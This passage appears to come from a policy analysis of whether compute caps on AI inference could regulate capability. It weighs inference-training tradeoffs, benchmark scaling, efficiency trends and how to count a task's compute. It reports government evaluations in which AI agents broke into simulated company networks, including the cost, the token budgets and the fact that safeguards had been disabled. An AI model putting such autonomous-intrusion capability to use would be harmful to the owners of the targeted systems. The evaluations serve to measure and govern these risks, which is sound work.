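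A single multiplier is usable here because better training methods tend to improve a model's text prediction in general, and researchers can compare methods on that one smooth measure. The multiplier is still a loose approximation. Over two years, the annual estimates of 2 and 6 compound to 4 and 36, a ninefold difference. It also excludes improvements made after training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* reports that some of these improved performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, at less than 1 percent of the cost.

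AI companies have used effective compute to decide when to test a model again. In 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for new evaluations after every fourfold increase, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework after every twofold increase. If Anthropic's algorithms had become three times as efficient, a third more physical compute would have been enough to trigger new tests. The factor doesn't have to be exact for this purpose, because an error only makes a test happen earlier or later, whereas an error in a legal limit could permit a dangerous system or prohibit a harmless one.

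### How much training inference can replace

A similar multiplier for inference would convert extra inference into the amount of training it replaces. Ord's rule of thumb, in which each tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of training, is an attempt at one. The research behind it dates from 2023, when Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson compared several techniques in Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*. They expected different exchanges for different kinds of task:

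| Kind of task | Extra inference | Training compute it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't depend on specific facts or skills | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Tasks that need step-by-step reasoning or can be split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Tasks where answers are cheap to check and failures cost little | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

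The rate in every row is consistent with Ord's rule, and the rows differ mainly in how far extra inference can keep substituting for training compute. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOPs runs with 10,000 times its usual inference. On most language tasks, it would perform like a model trained with about 10^25 FLOPs, because the substitution stops after a hundredfold increase in inference. On step-by-step reasoning, it would reach about 10^26. It could get near Ord's figure of 10^27 only on tasks where answers are easy to check.

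The rate at which inference can replace training can also change as a system improves. Villalobos and Atkinson tested programs for the board game Hex, which search through possible moves before choosing one. For weak programs, about 40 times more search replaced 10 times more training. For strong ones, about 13 times more search replaced 40 times more training. Close to perfect play, neither could replace the other.

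Newer data fit the rule of thumb fairly well on average. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) collected published scores for many models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best models trained with about 10^24 FLOPs used 1.6 million inference tokens to score 70 percent, while those trained with about 10^25 used 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla describes the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

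The gap in FLOPs is probably smaller, since models with less training tend to have fewer parameters. If the parameter count grows with the square root of training compute, a common rule for efficient training, the less trained models need about a third as many FLOPs per token. Using 14 times as many tokens would then have taken only four or five times as many FLOPs.

The averages hide large differences between individual models. OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on the same day, and trained the larger one with about nine times as much compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model gained 5.15 times as much from each additional token. On tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer service, the smaller model gained more. A conversion factor measured on one of these benchmarks would be badly wrong for the other.

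### Trying again

The simplest way to use more inference is to let an agent try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
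| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A hundred attempts at a task use about 100 times as many FLOPs as one attempt, whatever the task. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, a hundred attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 63 percent. If each has a 0.01 percent chance, they raise it to only about 1 percent. If the agent already succeeds 90 percent of the time, they can add at most 10 percentage points.

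A model's average benchmark score is not enough to predict how much additional tries would help. Suppose two models both score 1 percent. One has a 1 percent chance of solving any task on each try, while the other always solves one task in a hundred and never solves the rest. After 100 tries at each task, the first model will have solved about 63 percent of the tasks, and the second still only 1 percent.

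The formula also assumes that someone can recognize a success. A hundred tries at a task with a 1 percent success rate produce, on average, one right answer and 99 wrong ones. A user who picks one at random is right 1 percent of the time, the same as with a single try. Repeated attempts are therefore most useful where answers are easy to check, as when a programmer has automatic tests or a mathematician has a proof checker. Failed attempts must also do little harm to the user's goal. An intruder can easily tell whether a password worked, but 99 wrong guesses may lock the account or alert the defenders.

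Villalobos and Atkinson used published results for AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that solves programming contest problems, to estimate how much checking matters. If AlphaCode could submit only ten of its candidate programs, about 28 times more sampling could replace ten times more training, but sampling beyond that replaced no further training. If it could submit all of them, a million times more sampling could replace 10,000 times more training at close to perfect accuracy. They had low confidence in the larger figure because it extends their curve over twice the range of the data. On a set of mathematics problems, the gains from repeated sampling leveled off even with unlimited submissions. They expected that few economically important tasks would allow answers to be checked so easily, but named hacking and chip design as possible exceptions.

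Two studies from 2024 found similar results with newer language models. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al.) found that the share of problems solved by at least one attempt kept rising with more samples. But without an automatic way to check the answers, the usual methods of choosing among attempts stopped improving after several hundred samples. Snell and colleagues found that a small model with extra inference could outperform one 14 times larger, but mainly on problems the small model already solved some of the time. More training worked better on the hardest problems.

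### OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 did unusually well on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports results on 100 puzzles at two compute settings. With six samples per puzzle, o3 scored 75.7 percent at $26 per puzzle. With 1,024 samples, it scored 87.5 percent at $4,560 per puzzle. The second setting used 172 times as much compute, so each tenfold increase added about five points. The first setting cost about $35 per puzzle solved, while each additional puzzle solved at the second setting cost about $38,000.

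The earlier GPT-4o had scored 5 percent, so most of o3's improvement over it was already present at six samples, though that still took about 335,000 tokens per puzzle. ARC Prize doubts that any amount of compute would have brought GPT-4 close to o3's results. On a separate public set of 400 puzzles that people find straightforward, o3 failed about 9 percent even at the higher setting.

OpenAI had trained o3 on part of the public ARC-AGI data. The dollar amounts use the price of a later product, and the version tested was not the one OpenAI released in April 2025. The result shows that a model can make some use of a very large budget, but it is weak evidence of what the same budget would achieve elsewhere.

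### Larger budgets for agents

In March 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, worked with the security company Irregular to test agents on the two organizations' private hacking tasks with much larger token budgets than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Agents solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less from the larger budgets. A run at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, which an ordinary user can afford.

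AISI also measures an agent's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the hardest tasks that the agent completes 80 percent of the time. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, increased the best models' horizon about sevenfold, from about 2 hours to 14. These results are the best evidence that regulators have good reason to care about inference, because a safety test that stopped at 2.5 million tokens would have missed most of what the models could do.

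*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a wider study from the same institute, found much less consistent gains. It tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Each agent could use up to 30 million tokens and submit answers repeatedly. When an agent's text grew too long, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary so that the agent could continue. Each model attempted every task ten times, five with feedback on whether its answers were right and five without. The table shows the average gain from raising each benchmark's usual token limit.

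| Benchmark | Usual limit | New limit | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

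The gains on the first two benchmarks varied between models by about as much as the average gain, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. But on HealthBench, all six models had stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, and that contrast is too large to come from noise alone.

The gains in software were small partly because the agents had already used many tokens. In AISI's summary of the research, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25 percent. Going from 16 million to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro added only 0.3 points. A million extra tokens that would help early in a run can therefore add almost nothing later.

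How an agent divides its inference budget also affects how many problems it solves. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that had the same total budget, counting a question as solved if any of the ten got it right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the long run solved 42 percent of the questions and the ten short runs solved 61 percent. On FrontierMath, splitting the budget helped by only about 3 points on average, and the three newest OpenAI and Anthropic models did worse with it. FrontierMath problems take a long time to work through, so a short run may end before the agent makes much progress.

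Feedback made a large difference without adding much computation. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model submit further answers raised scores by 25 points when the software told it whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when it did not. Without feedback, almost all unsolved runs on that benchmark ended because the model kept giving essentially the same answer. A regulator could not tell from FLOPs alone whether an agent had such feedback.

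McFadyen and colleagues describe these plateaus as properties of their setup. A better search program, or a way to check medical answers, might make more tokens useful on HealthBench. This weakens any claim that inference has reached a natural limit. It also means that a regulator could not assume a conversion factor taken from a benchmark would still hold after someone improved the scaffolding.

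### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Extra inference sometimes lowers accuracy. The scores above count the best answer a model submitted, even if it later submitted a different one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro did not fall, because models kept their correct solutions.

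In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to bring out this problem. Some were simple counting questions with irrelevant details added, which models were more likely to get wrong when they reasoned longer. The tasks are artificial, so they provide little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. Comparisons between models point the same way but are weaker evidence, because a weak model may need more tokens without being harmed by them. Ruiloba Portilla found that the model that used the most tokens usually did not score highest, and in Bai and colleagues' coding tests the model that used the most tokens was also the least accurate.

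A FLOP limit can therefore leave an agent's performance unchanged or even improve it. If a model reaches its best answer to a medical question early, a limit that ends the run there prevents the model from replacing that answer with a worse one.

### How much of recent progress comes from inference

Reasoning models improved on their predecessors for two reasons that are hard to separate. Developers trained them further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers to practice problems, and the models write much longer reasoning before they answer. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate the two effects by comparing Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model from Anthropic, with an earlier Sonnet model that he assumed was its starting point.

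Ord plotted the reasoning model's scores at different lengths of reasoning and drew a line through them. The gap between this line and the older model's score at the same number of tokens is the gain from better training. The rest of the improvement comes from longer reasoning. On a set of difficult competition mathematics problems, the total gain was 34 points, with 6 from training and 28 (82 percent) from reasoning up to 30 times as long. Longer reasoning accounted for 63 percent of the gain on GPQA Diamond and 92 percent on a practice version of a US mathematics exam.

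Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had attributed only about half of the gain in the same models to longer reasoning. They measured the effect of training by turning the model's extended reasoning off. But as they noted, the model still wrote about twice as much as its predecessor with extended reasoning off, and Ord attributes the benefit of those extra tokens to inference. Epoch AI has also stressed the role of training in a different pair of models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on GPQA Diamond, and o1 scored 77 percent at its high reasoning setting, after additional training that probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Epoch AI thinks spending the same compute on further pre-training would have changed the score very little.

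The two accounts can be reconciled. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to use long reasoning well, and much of the benefit appears only when the model reasons at length. The share of the gain credited to training or to inference therefore depends partly on which is added first. Ord's method measures how much worse the trained model would do if it had to write less, which is what matters for a cap. On these three benchmarks, the model would lose most of its advantage. That is a good argument for paying attention to inference, though it rests on one pair of models and on exam questions that need no tools.

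Ruiloba Portilla accepts that inference matters but disputes that it makes training thresholds obsolete. At any given number of inference tokens, models with more training scored higher, and gains from extra tokens diminished in every half-year period with available data. However, the number of tokens models could use before they stopped improving generally grew over time. Published benchmark scores also mostly come from standard settings, so they may understate what a determined user could achieve with repeated attempts and a reliable way to check the results. On balance, the data support Ord's later view that inference scaling complicates training thresholds without making them useless.

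In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi puts the training compute of DeepSeek's R1 at about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOPs, roughly a third of the European threshold, and notes that the model still matched the performance OpenAI had reported for o1. Caparelli Piochi wants developers to declare the largest reasoning budget their models can use and to test for dangerous capabilities at that budget.

### What a general theory predicts

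The formula for repeated attempts explains why success often rises by equal steps with each doubling of the budget. An agent will probably solve a task once the number of tries exceeds 1/p, where p is its chance of success per try. If a benchmark's tasks range from certain success down to a one-in-a-million chance per try, with equal numbers of tasks in each factor of ten, then each tenfold increase in tries adds about a sixth of the tasks, or 17 points, to the agent's score. The curve flattens after a few million tries, when no tasks remain to solve. If the tasks instead ranged down to one in a thousand, each tenfold increase would add about 33 points, and the curve would flatten after a few thousand tries.

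Ellis-Mohr and colleagues derive similar results from a more general model. They treat reasoning as a partly random walk through a network of skills, in which harder tasks require the model to find and correctly apply more skills. They calculate the chance of success and the compute used by several methods, including a single chain of reasoning, a branching search and a vote among many answers. They predict that accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, and that the best method depends on the difficulty of the task and the capability of the model. They also predict that reasoning can produce sudden gains on tasks where making models larger no longer helps.

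The theory reproduces patterns that researchers had already observed, which is only modest evidence for it. More importantly for regulation, it predicts the shape of the curve but not a single slope that applies to every system. To estimate a success rate from a FLOP count, a regulator would also need to know the task's difficulty, the model's ability and the search method, which would already provide most of the information the FLOP count was meant to provide.

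### What a limit would prevent

The most promising argument for a limit comes from AISI's finding that longer tasks need more compute. Across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, the fewest tokens any agent used to succeed grew with the time a skilled person would need. A task ten times as long took roughly five to ten times as many tokens. One of AISI's simulated company networks, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours to break into. No model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a limit of 10 million would have prevented the successful break-ins.

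However, the capability gained from extra inference varies widely between tasks and changes as models improve. AISI estimated in February 2026 that, with a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, models' time horizon for cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, models could complete tasks almost six times as long within the same limit after a year.

Because success rises gradually with the logarithm of the budget, there is no obvious place to set a limit. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30 percent of the time with 50 million. If the increase is logarithmic, a limit of 10 million tokens would leave the model at 17.5 percent. Two independent runs at that limit would have a 32 percent chance of at least one success, slightly more than one 50-million-token run, and would use only 20 million tokens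 in total. The limit would still affect tasks that need more than 10 million tokens in one run, since restarting would not help with those.

A newer model can also succeed where an older one has failed even with extra inference. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of compute. A real attack would probably be harder, because AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

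Two years earlier, o3 at its higher setting had cost about 90 times as much per visual puzzle. Prices have fallen since then, and dollar costs don't directly measure FLOPs, but the comparison shows that the size of a computation is a poor measure of its danger. A limit of 10 million tokens would have prevented the attack on The Last Ones, but it would also stop the average SWE-Marathon run, which is ordinary software work.

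## Models designed to need less inference

Developers also try to reduce the computation a task takes. Osogami gives the example of OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model released in April 2025 and built for cheap inference. At launch, its output tokens cost $4.40 per million, about a ninth of the price for the larger o3. In OpenAI's own tests, o4-mini scored slightly higher than o3 on a US mathematics exam. A compute limit that kept a user of o3 from finishing a task might not have affected a user of o4-mini.

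Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November, matched GPT-6 Astra's overall benchmark score at about 15 percent of the cost per task. GPT-6 Astra was only about two months older.

Sol does not necessarily perform 15 percent as many FLOPs. Its price per token is a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's for output and new input, and a tenth for cached input. If the two models used the same tokens, Sol would cost between 10 and 20 percent as much, so the lower prices alone could explain the whole saving. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that both new models get better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, so FLOPs may have fallen too, but outsiders can't tell by how much without knowing the number of active parameters.

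According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol, an earlier version of Sol, cost 31 percent less per task than its predecessor even though it produced roughly 10 to 30 percent more output tokens. OpenAI had halved the price of cached input and left the main prices unchanged, so the saving must have come from cheaper input or fewer input tokens.

GPT-6 Astra's tokens, by contrast, cost 2.5 times as much as those of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used the fewest tokens of any agent in the Artificial Analysis (2026) coding index. A cap on tokens would favor such a model even if each token took far more FLOPs.

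### Which methods reduce FLOPs

Developers have several ways to make inference cheaper, and some of them leave the FLOP count unchanged.

| Method | How it works | FLOPs per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | Fewer parameters, often with more training to compensate | Lower | Lower |
| Sparser model | Each token uses a smaller share of the parameters | Lower | Lower in large batches, sometimes higher in small ones |
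| Distillation | A student model learns from the outputs of a stronger or slower teacher | Lower if the student is smaller or writes less | Usually lower |
| Lower precision | The chip works with shorter numbers | Unchanged if every operation counts equally | Lower |
| Shorter reasoning | Training rewards right answers that take fewer tokens | Lower | Lower |
| Better serving | Larger batches and faster software | Mostly unchanged | Lower |

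A developer can shorten a model's reasoning by subtracting a small penalty for each token from its reward for a right answer. A correct solution of 2,000 tokens then gets a higher reward than a correct one of 10,000, and the model gradually drops steps that don't help. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra to complete tasks with fewer tokens and retries.

More efficient serving can lower prices quickly. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model at the time, by roughly 80 percent three weeks after launch. The company credited more efficient serving, though cheaper Chinese models had also put pressure on its prices. If Luna's design stayed the same, a spending limit then allowed about five times as much work, while a FLOP limit allowed about as much as before. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*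 also describes a separate charge for speed, with GPT-5.6 Sol running up to 2.5 times as fast as normal for twice the price and no change in ability.

### Moving computation into training

Distillation reduces inference compute by using more compute in training. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model describes training several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1. On a set of competition mathematics questions, R1 scored 79.8 percent. A distilled model with 7 billion parameters scored 55.5 percent using about a fifth of R1's FLOPs per token. Another with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent but saved only about a tenth of the FLOPs per token, because R1 is sparse and uses just 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

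The extra training can quickly save more compute than it uses. Suppose a teacher with 100 billion active parameters generates 10,000 tokens to solve a problem, which takes 2 × 10^15 FLOPs. A student with 10 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10^14 FLOPs to generate the same number of tokens. The developer uses 2 × 10^21 FLOPs to generate a million solutions with the teacher and another 6 × 10^20 to train the student on them. The student saves 1.8 × 10^15 FLOPs per problem, so it makes up for this extra compute after about 1.4 million problems. A popular service could reach that number within a day.

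A cap of 10^15 FLOPs per task would stop the teacher but not the student. A training threshold would probably miss the computation that moved into training, because the extra training in this example is only about 1/3,800 of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOPs, whether or not the law counts the teacher's share.

AlphaGo Zero repeated the process many times, with the program acting as its own teacher. DeepMind's network looked at a position on the Go board and estimated both how good each move was and who would win. Training then went through a loop:

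1. The program used the network to look ahead, running 1,600 simulations before each move. This search usually found better moves than the network's first guess.
2. The program played a whole game against itself in this way.
3. DeepMind's software adjusted the network so that its first guess moved closer to the result of the search, and its prediction of the winner moved closer to the actual result.
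4. The improved network guided the next searches, which found better moves still.

The final version played 29 million games over 40 days. At around 200 moves per game and 5.4 × 10^13 FLOPs per search, the searches took about 3 × 10^23 FLOPs.

After this training, the network could play without any search, by choosing the move it rated highest after a single pass. That takes about 1/1,600 of the computation of a training search. DeepMind gave the network alone an Elo rating of 3,055, on a scale where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven. AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015, was rated 3,144, but it needed search on 176 graphics chips. A cap of one pass per move would have severely weakened play early in training, but by 2017 it would have allowed play at nearly AlphaGo Fan's level.

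Search still made AlphaGo Zero much stronger. With search, its rating was 5,185, and the network alone would be expected to win about one game in 200,000 against it. A cap on inference compute would therefore have kept the program far below its best. But the program would still have improved under the cap, because training made it play better at every level of search.

Osogami's self-training agent could do something similar with ordinary tasks by fine-tuning its model on the plans that worked. One attempt, a 40-round session like the one in the earlier examples, takes 8 × 10^16 FLOPs with a 70-billion-parameter model. If the agent needs 100 attempts to find a successful plan, the search takes 8 × 10^18 FLOPs. Each training pass over the successful session adds 2.4 × 10^17 FLOPs, three times as much as the session, because training includes a backward pass. If the training works, the agent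 can handle the next similar task in one attempt, with a hundredth of the computation the search took.

A cap of 10^18 FLOPs per task would stop the original search but none of the repeats. It would matter most the first time anyone solved a problem, and a licensed laboratory could run that first search and release the trained model. Osogami also expects the agent to use the saved computation for harder planning, so its abilities would grow under a constant cap.

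Osogami tested no such agent, and Go is a somewhat favorable comparison. A Go program can play millions of games with exact rules and a clear winner, while contract negotiation has neither exact rules nor a clear winner. One successful session would also rarely teach a model a reliable habit. More training doesn't always shorten inference, either. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that reinforcement learning often makes new tasks possible because it teaches a model to use longer outputs well.

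### How much of the price fall is a fall in computation

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 47 percent per quarter, or 13-fold per year. They found the cheapest way to reach various scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Costs fell faster in mathematics (16- to 19-fold per year) than in games (7- to 10-fold).

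In their most striking example, a model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond in January 2025 for 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for 0.04 cents, 725 times less. If that comparison uses Luna's price after the July cut, a factor of about five in the decrease came from lowering the price of the same model.

A regulator who counts FLOPs needs to know how much of the fall in price comes from doing less computation. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate this from the effects of cheaper hardware and smaller profit margins. They multiplied the tokens that models used on benchmarks by the lowest available prices between April 2024 and November 2025. They then estimated how fast the price of a given score fell among models that were the best value when they appeared.

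To remove the effect of profit margins, they repeated the calculation with open models only. Any company can host those, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. Then they divided by the improvement in hardware, which had reduced the cost of computation by about 30 percent a year. They attribute the rest to better algorithms. Multiplying the factors in the table gives the total.

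| Part of the yearly price fall | GPQA Diamond (science) | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller profit margins | 1.2 times | 2.5 times |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Better algorithms | 3.2 times | 3.3 times |
| Total | 5.3 times | 11.7 times |

The two totals differ by more than a factor of two, but the estimates for algorithms are almost the same. This agreement is encouraging, although the 90 percent interval for science is wide, from 1.5 to 6.8. An earlier paper by the same team, *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference*, gave a range of 3 to 10.

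Even the lower figure may overstate the saving in FLOPs. "Better algorithms" here means everything that remains after the adjustments, including larger batches and faster serving software, which reduce cost but not the number of operations. The saving was also much smaller for typical models. Among all open models, including poor-value ones, the price of a given science score did not fall at all after adjusting for hardware. But someone trying to do as much as possible under a cap would choose the most efficient model, so the estimate for the best-value models is more relevant.

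### How fast a fixed cap loosens

If the computation needed for a task falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years

work allowed = original cap × g^t,

where the FLOPs that the work would have taken at the start serve as the measure. For a low estimate, g can be 3.2, the figure for open models on science questions. A high estimate of 8.2 comes from Gundlach and colleagues' result for all models in mathematics, adjusted for hardware but not for profit margins. The table applies both to a cap of 10^18 FLOPs per task.

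| After | Low estimate (3.2 times a year) | High estimate (8.2 times a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.2 × 10^18 | 8.2 × 10^18 |
| 2 years | 1.0 × 10^19 | 6.7 × 10^19 |
| 3 years | 3.3 × 10^19 | 5.5 × 10^20 |
| 5 years | 3.4 × 10^20 | 3.7 × 10^22 |

The cap becomes ten times as loose in about two years on the low estimate and in 13 months on the high one. Treating Epoch AI's 13-fold annual fall in price as a fall in FLOPs would make the cap seem about 2,200 times as loose after three years, which is 67 times the low estimate.

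These benchmarks test answers to questions, so the rates might not apply to agents. The AI Security Institute's hacking tests provide a rough check. With a fixed token limit, the length of the tasks that models could complete grew almost sixfold a year, and a task ten times as long took five to ten times as many tokens. These figures imply that the tokens needed for a given task fell by a factor of 3.4 to 5.9 per year, which is within the table's range. The check counts tokens instead of FLOPs, so it would overstate the reduction in compute if the newer models were larger.

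The loosening may be fastest for the abilities that worry regulators most. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the price of reaching the highest band of science scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. Roodman and Bye likewise found that the price of a newly reached score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability, so the computation needed probably falls less steeply than the price.

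### Saving on whatever the law counts

Companies already try to reduce FLOPs when this saves money, so a FLOP cap would change their choices mainly where using fewer FLOPs costs more. In the earlier comparison of two Qwen models, the sparse one used a quarter fewer FLOPs but cost about three times as much to run on a single chip. A company close to the cap might choose the sparse model anyway, and users would then pay more for agents that are no less capable.

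A cap on tokens instead of FLOPs would encourage other designs, such as larger models that write less or tokenizers that fit more text into each token. Researchers have also built models that run through the same layers several times before writing each token. These models can reason for longer without using more tokens, and the 2N formula would underestimate their FLOPs.

A limit on arithmetic capacity would encourage a shift to chips with more memory bandwidth. This shift is already happening without a limit, according to a November 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. A data center that followed the average but kept its FLOP/s constant could do about 1.8 times as much agent work at the end of the year with the same models.

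Some of this reduction in inference compute would be welcome, since more efficient models use less electricity. But it would also make the FLOP count a worse measure of capability over time, because developers would improve fastest at lowering the count regulators relied on.

### Lowering the cap as models improve

Aguirre and other supporters of compute limits reasonably reply that an agency can lower the cap over time. To keep the cap of 10^18 FLOPs equally strict, the agency would have to lower it to about 3 × 10^16 after three years on the low estimate, or 2 × 10^15 on the high one.

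The agency would have to choose a rate before it knew the right one. If it used the low estimate and the high one was correct, the cap would be 17 times too loose after three years. The opposite mistake would make it 17 times too strict. Reviewing the cap every two years would add to the error, leaving it 10 to 67 times looser than intended just before each change. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the EU AI Act has no formula for automatically updating its training threshold. Two years after the Act became law, the threshold had not changed.

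An agency could avoid guessing by testing new models every few months and setting the cap just below the compute a dangerous task requires. But those tests would also show which models can do the task, so the agency could use the results to regulate those models directly.

Harmless work would stay under a falling cap only if it became more efficient as fast as the cap fell. The 40-round session starts at 8 percent of the 10^18 cap. If its user always switches to the most efficient model, the session stays at about 8 percent of the cap as it falls. If the user keeps the same model, perhaps because a hospital or bank has approved only that one, the session exceeds the cap after about 26 months on the low estimate and 14 on the high one.

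Upgrading doesn't help enough if efficiency improves faster for dangerous tasks than for ordinary ones. Suppose the agency lowers the cap 8.2-fold a year to keep up with a dangerous task, while the compute an ordinary task needs falls only 3.2-fold a year. An ordinary task that starts at 1 percent of the cap reaches it after almost five years. With the science benchmark's rates of 31 and 1.7, it reaches the cap in 19 months. The second case is extreme because those rates are price changes, and the fastest ones tend not to last.

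Ordinary work is also becoming more demanding. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, as models became larger and reasoned for longer. FLOPs probably rose at least as fast, because a dollar buys more computation each year. If the most demanding legitimate jobs triple in size each year while the cap falls 3.2-fold, a job that starts at 1 percent of the cap reaches it in about two years.

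The reply works better for a very high limit. The team of 1,000 agents in the earlier example uses only 1/5,000 of Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s. If the team kept the same model and size, the agency could lower that cap for about seven years on the low estimate, or about four on the high estimate, before it affected the team.

Lowering the cap would also bring it closer to what people can run at home. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the most capable models by a year or less. To keep an ability out of reach for longer than that, the agency would have to enforce its cap on personal computers as well as in data centers.

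## What counts as one run, and who can count it

A cap on compute per task needs a rule for which computations belong to the task. This question mostly didn't arise in the earlier examples, because one agent worked alone on one text from start to finish. But many agents start other agents, read what other agents wrote earlier, and stop to wait for people. The regulator's choice of what to include can then change the total by more than any of the counting errors in the earlier sections.

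### One task, four totals

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its billing software to a new database. The agent runs on a model with 70 billion parameters and works as follows:

1. It searches the company's files and finds a plan that another agent computed last week. That agent made 100 attempts, and an automatic test picked the best one.
2. It starts ten sub-agents. Each checks one part of the software against the plan and reports back.
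3. After 20 rounds, it shows its proposed changes to a manager, who types "yes".
4. It works for another 20 rounds to make the changes.

The main agent uses 8 × 10^16 FLOPs, as many as the 40-round session in the earlier examples, and so does each sub-agent. Last week's 100 attempts took 8 × 10^18 FLOPs in total. The company runs about 10,000 such sessions a month, and all the model's users together run 100 million.

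| Boundary | What it includes | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | The last and largest of the main agent's 40 requests to the model | 3.3 × 10^15 |
| Session | The main agent's 40 rounds | 8.0 × 10^16 |
| User | All the company's sessions in a month | 8 × 10^20 |
| Deployment | All sessions of all the model's users in a month | 8 × 10^24 |

The largest total is more than two billion times the smallest. The session is closest to what most people would call a task, but its boundaries are also unclear. If the manager's approval ends one session and begins another, the second takes only 5.3 × 10^16 FLOPs. If the sub-agents' work counts, the session totals 8.8 × 10^17, and adding last week's plan would bring it to 8.9 × 10^18. A cap of 10^18 FLOPs per task would allow the job under every reading except the last, although the agent does the same work in each.

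### Tracing every computation that mattered

Aguirre has proposed the most complete answer. An appendix to Keep the Future Human defines a "compute causal graph" for each output of an AI model. The graph contains every digital computation whose result, had it been different, could have changed the output. An accountant would build it by working backwards:

1. Count the inference that produced the output.
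2. Add the computations that went into whatever the model read.
3. Add the training of every neural network involved, including data preparation and fine-tuning. For a distilled model, add the training of its teacher.
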